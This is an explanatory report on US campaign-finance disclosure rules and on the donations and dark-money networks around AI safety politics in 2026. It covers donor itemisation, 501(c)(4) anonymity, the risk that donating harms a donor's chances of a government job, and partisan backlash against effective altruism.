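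When a federal committee names a donor who has passed the $200 threshold, it must also report the date and amount of her gift, according to the eCFR's *§ 104.8 Uniform reporting of receipts*. A campaign adds up a person's gifts over the whole election cycle, while a PAC or super PAC adds them up by calendar year. If an engineer gives $150 in December 2025 and $100 in January 2026, a campaign has to name her because she has given $250 in the cycle, but a PAC doesn't have to because she gave less than $200 in each year.

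Campaigns keep more information than they publish. They must record the name and address of everyone who gives more than $50, according to the FEC's *Recording receipts*. A commenter on *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* (DanielFilan, 2025) notes that anonymous cash gifts to a candidate are legal up to $50, but doubts that campaigns find them worth the trouble.

Congressional campaigns file reports every quarter, and more often in an election year. A gift of $1,000 or more that arrives between 20 days and 48 hours before an election becomes public within 48 hours of receipt. Super PAC donors can stay hidden for longer. The Intercept (2026) describes three super PACs that formed late in the Illinois primary campaign, using the reporting calendar to conceal their donors.

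Names stay in the FEC's records indefinitely. The agency's searchable data on individual donors go back to the late 1970s, so a gift made at 25 can still turn up in a search when the donor is 60.

### Small gifts through ActBlue and WinRed

The $200 threshold does not keep donors anonymous if they give through a conduit. The FEC's *Earmarked contributions* (2018) explains that a registered conduit must report every earmarked gift, whatever its size, with the donor's name and address. It must add the donor's occupation and employer only above $200. ActBlue's *The Small-dollar Donor’s Guide to FEC Filings* confirms that the platform itemises every federal donation. A $25 donor may therefore appear in ActBlue's filing but not in the candidate's.

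Tony McDonald challenged this rule in a Texas federal court in February 2025, after the FEC published two of his gifts, $50 from 2023 and $1 from 2019. He argued that naming such small donors violates the First Amendment and asked the court to have his gifts removed from the public record (Baker, 2025, *Tony McDonald v. FEC challenges itemization of certain conduit contributions (25-153)*). The court dismissed the case because he had not shown that the disclosure harmed him. The Fifth Circuit agreed in March 2026, calling his fears "speculation" (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Dismissal of Campaign Finance Disclosure Suit Upheld on Appeal*), and refused to rehear the case in June (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

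The courts never decided whether the rule is constitutional, and Congress may not have meant to impose it. The Institute for Free Speech (2023), which opposes many campaign-finance rules, told the FEC that the statute is at best silent on whether conduits must name donors below $200.

Someone who collects cheques from colleagues and forwards them to a campaign can become a conduit too, unless she has a significant position in the campaign and its permission to raise money. A conduit must forward each cheque within 10 days and, within another 30 days, send the FEC a letter naming every contributor, including those who gave $20. People who cannot give to a candidate, such as a colleague on a work visa, cannot act as conduits.

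### State races

The FEC does not cover gifts to candidates for state office. Each state has its own database and disclosure threshold ($100 in California). Anyone tracking what AI company employees gave to the state legislators who write AI laws therefore has to search state by state.

Such searches can reveal new information about donors. In *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, Beale (2026) found gifts that employees made while the state's lawmakers were considering AI safety rules. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) found that Brown had given $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Blackburn had helped defeat the Senate's compromise on state AI laws in 2025.

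Shultz was less certain about a $25,000 gift to a Texas group that recruits Republicans for local office. The donor had Brown's name and middle initial, worked at Anthropic and lived in San Francisco, but gave his occupation as "engineer", whereas Brown usually lists a more senior title. The match is probably right, but the same evidence would be much weaker if the name were more common or the employer larger.

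### How trackers match donors to employers

Transformer's tracker matches donors to employers by grouping variants of a company's name under one label, and it replaces old entries when a committee amends a report. It also follows gifts through conduits such as ActBlue and WinRed to the final recipient. A $3,500 gift through ActBlue could otherwise count twice, because donations above the threshold appear in both the platform's filing and the campaign's.

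The employer field causes most of the problems. Donors fill it in themselves, and it can be out of date. Filings still listed one researcher at OpenAI after a move to Anthropic. The field can also be blank, because a committee only has to show that it made "best efforts" to get the information, according to the FEC. Someone who writes "Google" might work on AI safety or on advertising sales. A researcher's husband who gives from the same household income will appear under his own employer, and a $50 gift through a conduit may have no employer listed.

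Donor names can also be inconsistent or missing. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists Public First Action under two slightly different spellings, which makes one organisation look like two donors. It gives the name of an $85,000 donor as "Redacted". Totals for a whole company are still useful if a few entries are wrong, but conclusions about one person require checking the original filing.

### Why 501(c)(4) donors usually stay hidden

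Federal law does not require a 501(c)(4) that lobbies or runs advertisements about policy to publish its donors' names. If it advertises about candidates, it may have to name some donors, but mainly those who gave for that purpose. The Nation's *An Appeals Court Strikes a Blow to Campaign Finance Reform* traces part of this gap to a 2007 FEC ruling on advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election. Congress had required groups to name the donors behind these advertisements, but the FEC limited the requirement to people who gave specifically to pay for them, and few donors put that purpose in writing.

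A 501(c)(4) can also hide donors by giving their money to a super PAC, whose filings then name only the nonprofit (Washington Examiner, *Democrats on track to lose their dark money ‘security blanket’*).

Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to give the IRS its donors' names. The group still reports the amount of each large contribution, generally $5,000 or more from one donor in a year, and keeps the names in its own files. Its tax return is public, so outsiders may eventually learn that someone gave $10 million without learning who it was. Charities still send the IRS the names of their large donors, but only private foundations have to make those names public.

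Institutional donors are easier to trace than individuals because a nonprofit's own return lists its larger grants. Outsiders know from such a return that the Coefficient Giving Action Fund supported Americans for Responsible Innovation. An individual's gift of the same size would not have created a public record of this kind.

Some states go further:

- **Arizona:** under a law that voters passed in 2022, a group that spends more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide race must trace contributions above $5,000 back to their original source.
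- **California:** a nonprofit that spends heavily on state elections can have to register and name the donors whose money it used.
- **New York:** a group that spends more than $15,000 and at least 3 per cent of its budget on lobbying the state must generally name donors who gave more than $2,500. A 501(c)(4) can ask for an exemption if disclosure would probably lead to threats or reprisals.

New York's rule matters most to AI safety donors because it covers lobbying on laws such as the RAISE Act. None of the three rules applies to money spent only on a race for Congress.

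Anonymous donors can also be named years after they give. The nonprofit Americans for Job Security spent more than $20 million on advertisements helping Republicans in 2010 and 2012. After years of litigation, it accepted that it was a political committee and had to reveal its donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Adelson, Thiel Among Givers to GOP Group Forced to Reveal Donors*.

### Public First Action's anonymous $24.3 million

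In February 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic's first $20 million for Public First Action would pay for election advertising. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic did not reveal that its gift could not be used to influence elections until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions from government contractors.

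Filings in April showed that Public First Action had given its three super PACs at least $5.5 million. Transformer inferred that this money must have come from donors other than Anthropic. Public First Action declined to discuss those donors. Six individuals had also given directly to the super PACs, and their names were public.

The sum has since more than quadrupled. According to Koltai, filings showed that by early November Public First Action had given $24.3 million: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. Both of Anthropic's gifts carried the restriction, which Anthropic (2026) applied to state and local elections too. If Public First Action kept to it, all $24.3 million came from donors it has not named. Citation Needed lists about $4.3 million in gifts to the super PACs from other sources, with the latest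 dated gift in June.

Anthropic's money may still have made these transfers easier, because election work cannot be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity. If Public First Action had spent $24.3 million on elections and nothing else, it would have broken that rule. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, elections would make up only 38 per cent of its spending. The restricted money can therefore allow the group to spend more unrestricted money from anonymous donors on elections.

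Outsiders also have trouble telling education from electioneering. In one advertisement, Public First Action said New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. It didn't tell them to vote for him, so the advertisement may count as education.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future, by contrast, raised its election money directly through its super PAC, so anyone could trace contributions from Greg Brockman through Think Big to the attacks on Bores.

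The funding of Leading the Future's policy advertising is less open. The group launched the 501(c)(4) Build American AI in 2025 to run advertisements promoting the AI industry's agenda in Congress, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). According to Transformer, the nonprofit almost certainly had other, undisclosed donors.

Later figures support that. Build American AI had about $50 million in cash at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Koltai reports that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $40 million to Think Big and American Mission. Even if the other $12 million all went to Build American AI, at least $38 million of its cash must have come from elsewhere. That money could be from the same investors, but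 the public can't check.

In April, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) that Transformer found giving money to super PACs. Build American AI may soon do the same. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the nonprofit planned its own super PAC, Building the Future, to support state and federal candidates. If Build American AI pays for the super PAC from its existing funds, Leading the Future's network will have the same kind of anonymous election money as its rival.

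Leading the Future's super PACs also reveal little about whom they pay. Campaign Legal Center alleges in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission sent almost all their spending through two companies set up to hide the real suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that the companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By October more than $30 million had gone through such companies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis.

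### The argument over anonymity

Supporters of disclosure argue that voters need to know who is paying to persuade them. Issue One's *Mystery Money Report Tipsheet* (2020) adds that donors' names help the press hold politicians and special interests to account. In the Bores race, where most of those names were missing, his rivals attributed the advertisements supporting him to Anthropic, the only known donor to Public First Action, although its gift could not pay for them. The donors who did pay remained unknown, so voters could not judge their motives and Bores could not answer for them.

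Names also let outsiders check whether a donor may legally give. A reporter who sees only "Public First Action" in a filing cannot tell whether a foreign national or a federal contractor supplied the money, though nothing suggests that either did.

Transformer also argues that Public First Action is inconsistent. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and accuses Leading the Future of hiding its real aims, but keeps its own donors secret. Transformer concedes that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes, since AI companies' disclosures help the public assess a dangerous product and campaign disclosures help prevent corruption. A group can reasonably support the first without the second, and a donor's name does not show whether an AI law is good. But opponents can easily use the contrast against Public First Action.

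Michael Cohen, who openly gave the network $500,000, told Transformer that the network's use of a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard." Many political groups do use 501(c)(4)s, which is generally legal unless the nonprofit acts as a straw donor. Straw-donor violations can be hard to prove, and penalties can take a long time. The watchdog group CREW accused several nonprofits of passing money to super PACs to hide who was supporting Eric Greitens, later governor of Missouri, and eventually sued the FEC for failing to act.

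The best argument for anonymity is that donors may face retaliation. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights group whose members had faced violence and lost jobs. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors' names to the state. An investor who backs strict AI rules might reasonably fear losing business with AI companies, and a researcher might worry about her career.

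The Court has been much less sympathetic to donor anonymity when the money pays for elections. It has upheld disclosure while allowing exceptions for groups whose donors would probably face threats or harassment. In *NRSC v. FEC*, the Supreme Court cited disclosure as one of the safeguards that made limits on coordinated party spending unnecessary. Advocates of disclosure can also cite the dozens of AI company employees who gave to Bores under their own names, but those employees felt safe enough to do so, so their example is little evidence of the risks other donors face.

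Brockman's gift to Leading the Future was public, so OpenAI's staff could object to it, and he stopped giving. Someone who favours disclosure would call that accountability, but a donor to Public First Action might see it as a good reason to stay anonymous.

Small donors have the strongest case for privacy because they have the least influence over politicians. But some of the largest donors get more privacy under federal law, which requires disclosure of a $1 gift through ActBlue but not of a $1 million gift to Public First Action.

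Public First Action could fix much of the problem without waiting for Congress. It could keep the names of donors to its policy work private and ask anyone who wants to pay for election advertising to give directly to its super PACs, as Cohen did. Some donors would probably refuse, and the network would have less to spend on candidates.

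## What giving can cost the donor and the cause

A gift to a candidate stays in public records for decades, so it can count against the donor when she applies for a government job. This risk affects a small group of donors, most of whom can foresee it. The gift can also help opponents of AI safety laws portray those laws as the project of a few rich people or of one party, which harms everyone who wants the laws, including people who never gave.

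### Government jobs that may depend on loyalty

An administration may lawfully choose its own supporters for about 4,000 political appointments. According to *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), a guide for people in AI safety, about 1,300 of these jobs need Senate confirmation, 500 are in the White House or similar offices, 750 are senior management jobs in agencies, and 1,500 are more junior policy jobs. Only a tiny fraction of the appointments relate to AI safety.

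About 2.4 million people work in the civil service, where managers must hire on merit. Federal law bars managers from favouring or punishing most of these employees over their politics. But the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* notes that this law excludes jobs of a "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character".

The Trump administration has weakened job protections for career staff who work on policy. Since 9 March 2026, a new rule has let agencies move "policy-influencing" jobs into a category called Schedule Policy/Career, where managers can dismiss people at will. Agencies suggested moving about 50,000 jobs, or 2 per cent of the federal workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule*. In June, President Trump ordered the transfer of thousands of these jobs. Opponents have sued, arguing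 in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* that the change would let the administration fire career staff for lack of personal loyalty.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026), which oversees federal hiring, answers that these will remain nonpartisan career jobs and points out that the rule prohibits loyalty tests and political discrimination. The dispute is about enforcement, because someone who believes she lost one of these jobs over a donation cannot use the normal appeals process and has to rely largely on policies that her own agency writes. An engineer who runs tests on AI models for the government therefore has less to fear than a colleague who drafts the policy on what to test.

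### Evidence that officials check donations

In the best-known story about the career risk of donating, someone reportedly lost a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The guide reports the story second-hand and gives no name, job or date. DanielFilan heard from several people in AI governance that gifts of under $10 had ruled people out of policy jobs.

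Such stories cannot show how often this happens. Officials rarely tell applicants why they chose someone else, and people who got a job despite an old donation have nothing to report. The guide's author, who works on technical questions rather than policy, consulted roughly seven policy people, who often disagreed. None of the stories the author heard involved a civil service job. A federal employee whom the author trusts said that donations made little difference for technical jobs below leadership level. The author guesses that giving Democrats more than $10,000 makes it about 20 per cent harder to join the civil service.

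The administration does look up donations for purposes other than hiring. A page on the White House website attacks the *Washington Post* for quoting a lawyer as an immigration expert without telling readers that she had donated to Kamala Harris, and it cites her FEC record. A personnel officer could run the same search just as easily.

The clearest case of an AI researcher losing a federal job apparently had nothing to do with donations. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, but replaced him before he had settled in. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official would say only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris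 Fall Stepping Down*, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House had realised Burns had worked for Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The case fits the guide's suggestion that public ties to AI safety may be a bigger obstacle than party. But Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time, so officials may have objected to Burns's former employer rather than his views on safety. Either way, an Anthropic researcher would still face the main obstacle even if she gave nothing to Democrats.

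### Why small gifts are the worst bargain

A personnel officer can see that a donor supported a Democrat whether the gift was $25 or $7,000. The larger gift does more harm to the donor's career, but not 280 times more, while the benefit to the candidate grows roughly in proportion to the amount. The guide therefore advises people who would give less than $500 a year not to give at all. Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, suggests that people with no record of giving to Democrats should give them either nothing or more than $1,000.

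The guide advises two groups to give nothing in most cases: people who are seriously considering a policy career and would work for a Republican administration, and students who do not know what they want to do. It offers everyone else a quiz, and advises anyone who scores at least 11 points not to give to Democrats.

Suppose a 32-year-old American with a PhD has worked at a large AI company for three years:

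| Quiz item | Points |
|---|---|
| Could get a security clearance | +2 |
| Works respectfully with people of any politics | +1 |
| At least two years at a big AI company | +1 |
| Reliable with emails and meetings | +1 |
| Regularly produces good research | +1 |
| At least 30 years old | +1 |
| Has a PhD | +1 |
| US citizen | +1 |
| Publicly associated with AI safety | −1 |
| **Total** | **8** |

She may give. If she would also accept the pay cut and insecurity of a job in the Trump administration, she gets three more points, for a total of 11, and should hold back from giving.

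The author meant 11 to be a hard score to reach, yet this fairly ordinary researcher reaches it just by being willing to serve. The author admits that adding points also produces odd results. Someone who would never work for a Republican president could score 11 on seniority and credentials, even though giving to a Democrat wouldn't keep her from any job she wanted.

The author expects that AI safety will need only one to five very senior people to take important government roles, and finds it hard to imagine it needing more than 40. If that is right, hundreds of technical researchers are protecting their option to take a government role, though few of them will use it.

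### Neyman's inequality

Eric Neyman turned the same trade-off into a calculation when he asked readers to support Alex Bores in October 2025. It needs two numbers from the donor:

- **p** is the chance that she will one day want a federal job.
- **r** is how much good she would do in that job, as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress.

Neyman estimated that donating $7,000 on launch day raised Bores's chance of winning by 0.07 percentage points, which made it worth 0.0007 of a Bores victory. He expected a few similar candidates to run later, so someone willing to give to all of them would do about three times as much good, or 0.002 of a victory.

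To find the career cost, he put the chance of a future administration that discriminates over donations at 50 per cent. Under such an administration, he thought a technical researcher's donations would have a 20 per cent chance of costing her a job she would otherwise have got. Together these make 10 per cent, so the expected loss is 0.1 × p × r. Giving does more good than harm if:

**0.1 × p × r < 0.002, or p × r < 2%**

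He doubled the figure from 20 to 40 per cent for governance researchers because he expected more screening for policy jobs. That halves the limit to 1 per cent.

Suppose a technical researcher has a 10 per cent chance of wanting a federal job, where she would do 3 per cent as much good as Bores would in Congress. The product is 0.3 per cent, far below her limit of 2 per cent, so she should give. For a governance researcher who would do just as much good in the job but has a 50 per cent chance of wanting it, the product is 1.5 per cent, and she should not give.

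The limit is lower for smaller gifts. At $500 it is 0.14 per cent, so the technical researcher should not donate. Her break-even point is $1,050, close to Stein-Perlman's $1,000. Neyman thought a typical safety researcher's figure was 0.1 or 0.2 per cent, which puts the break-even point between $350 and $700, roughly in line with the guide's $500.

The limit is also lower when a gift achieves less. By April 2026, Neyman thought $3,500 would raise Bores's chance by only about 0.012 percentage points. If later opportunities were no better, the limit for a technical researcher would be 0.36 per cent, and the researcher in the example would fall just within it.

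The 20 per cent figure is the weakest. It may be too high for an engineering job and is probably too low for a political appointment. If any gift to a Democrat were certain to keep the donor from getting an appointment under an administration that discriminates against such donors, the limit would be 0.4 per cent. Neyman also counted only the loss to the world, so a donor who would be miserable to lose a job she wanted has to add her own loss to the estimate.

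If someone has already given to Democrats, most of the harm is done, and another gift adds little. Undoing that record would take a convincing change of heart and about five times as much money given to Republicans, by the guide's estimate.

### Whether the fear is overdone

Marcus Abramovitch, who replied to Neyman's appeal, thought people in effective altruism were far too worried about these risks. He argued that most of them overestimate their chance of ever working in government, and that politicians forget. JD Vance, for example, became Trump's vice-president after once comparing him to Hitler.

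Another reader called this irresponsible advice for anyone seriously considering working in government, and reported that current officials believed the administration was illegally checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. Abramovitch then softened his claim by "maybe 20%" but stood by his general point.

Vance is a poor example for an ordinary applicant because he could use his public career to show that he had changed his mind. A personnel officer with hundreds of applications may reject a junior candidate without asking her to explain. Abramovitch's argument about the odds is stronger, since even a large penalty matters little to someone with a 2 per cent chance of wanting a federal job.

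Some green-card holders told Neyman they feared that giving would cause trouble when they applied for citizenship. He estimated a 1 to 2 per cent chance that a gift to Democrats would prevent someone from becoming a citizen, mostly in futures where the United States had become much more like a dictatorship. If a donor would pay $200,000 to avoid losing her path to citizenship, this risk adds $2,000 to $4,000 to the cost of her gift. She could instead give anonymously to a lobbying group.

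The danger is smaller outside government. The guide's author knew of no one whose donations had hurt their ability to run an organisation that did not work directly with the government. But congressional offices and some think tanks consider an applicant's party. A commenter on DanielFilan's post also noted that critics search the donations of an organisation's staff for evidence of bias. A research group that wants both parties to trust its work might worry if all its staff had donated to the same one.

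### The 2022 precedent

The damage to the cause is harder to calculate, but a 2022 House primary in Oregon gave donors a warning. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance and pandemic prevention, ran for an open seat with the support of many effective altruists. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a crypto billionaire and the movement's most famous donor, funded a super PAC that spent more than $10 million supporting him. A super PAC allied with Democratic House leaders added about $1 million, which several of Flynn's rivals jointly protested. Flynn lost by a wide margin to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator.

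The spending made an unknown candidate famous mainly for his backer. He had never held office, so voters had little else to judge him by.

Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. In December prosecutors charged him with fraud and with making illegal donations in other people's names. Prosecutors later dropped the campaign-finance charge because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it. Two of his colleagues pleaded guilty to campaign-finance offences. A jury convicted him of fraud, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the money they had received.

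The super PAC that supported Flynn disclosed its donor, and the straw-donor charge concerned other gifts. Nothing suggests that people who gave to Flynn within the contribution limits did anything wrong, but opponents rarely make that distinction. Scribner (2026) writes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Bankman-Fried's conviction damaged the whole movement's reputation. A donor who relies on one very rich ally shares some of the damage if he is later caught in a scandal, and she cannot check his accounts.

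### How opponents used safety money in 2026

Bores was a better-prepared candidate than Flynn, but he faced a similar attack when rivals presented him as a pawn in a proxy war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Even gifts that employees made against their own bosses' interests were framed as part of this rivalry. Pho and Waldron (2026) titled their analysis *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, although people at OpenAI had given to candidates, not to Anthropic.

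The attacks became national in September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for slower development. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an official effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

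That month, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser accused effective altruism of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", named Dario Amodei as one of the movement's builders and mentioned Bankman-Fried. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both say they are not effective altruists.

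Conservative writers traced the funding in more detail. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) questioned the independence of organisations that warn about AI. Strom (2026) called his column *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic, but the investment has no bearing on whether Anthropic's warnings are correct.

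Political donations probably did not cause this campaign. Scribner traces it to the call for a slowdown, which threatened Trump's policy of faster development. Sacks had also accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation well before the company gave Public First Action its first $20 million. When the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks used that support against the company, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. If AI safety donors had stayed out of the midterms, the administration would still have had a motive for the campaign, though less material to use in it.

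Effective altruism also has critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Super PAC gifts from researchers who earn millions make that argument easier to believe. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit", though this donor had invested in an AI company.

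The Democrats who complained about Guardrails Alliance's attacks on their party may not care which kind of safety donor paid for the attacks. Their party will control both chambers from January, so Democrats the group has annoyed may soon help decide which AI bills get a hearing.

So far the attacks have had few measurable effects. No poll appears to have tested whether learning about the donors reduces voters' support for AI safety laws. Bores rose to second place despite attacks on the money behind him. Later in September, Trump himself asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics think the campaign was meant to distract people from growing public concern about AI.

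No government body appears to have announced an inquiry into people for giving to AI safety candidates. But members of the effective altruism movement now have to answer accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

### The risk of becoming a one-party cause

Anthropic employees gave about $657,000 to Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, all of whom are Democrats. The two Senate candidates they supported in Michigan are also Democrats. A Republican who sees these donations could reasonably conclude that AI safety is a cause for Democratic donors.

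Losing Republican support would hurt the cause, because Republicans helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025 and a federal safety law will need some of their votes.

Officials already judge Anthropic partly by its associates. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that in June some were annoyed that the company had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat". That dispute was about access to Anthropic's models and had little to do with elections.

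Donors have a good reason for the imbalance. Democrats sponsored the best-known state laws, and Republicans with similar records were harder to find. If people who care about AI safety had refused to help Bores because of his party, he would have faced Leading the Future with fewer allies, and other legislators would have noticed. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost in November, so a balanced list of candidates would have had fewer winners.

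Newsweek's ratings of Congress suggest that AI safety is not yet a purely partisan issue. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) describes how Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown now gives to Republican causes and can speak to the White House on the company's behalf. Amodei has struggled to do the same. One senior official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

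Giving to both parties does not make an individual look neutral to a personnel office. The guide therefore suggests that each donor specialise in the party she prefers, so that both parties would have supporters in the field and each donor could still work for her own side. A commenter on *Considerations around career costs of political donations* hoped that if enough people gave across party lines over one issue, officials would stop reading their gifts as signs of party loyalty. The author doubted that such giving would ever become common enough.

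Specialising means that the best candidate in each party gets less money. For Bores the loss would have been small. If half of the 45 Anthropic employees who gave to him had supported Republicans instead, his primary campaign would have had about $79,000 less. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, that would have lost him roughly 110 votes in a race he lost by thousands. The money would have paid for 22 primary gifts of $3,500 to Republicans, if the donors could have found candidates who deserved them.

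The main obstacle is the shortage of such candidates, which is less severe in state legislatures than in Congress. Republican donors could start with the state lawmakers from their party who signed the 2025 letter against the ban, though signing a letter is much easier than sponsoring a bill. State races also cost far less than congressional races, so a few thousand dollars would make up a larger share of a candidate's budget.
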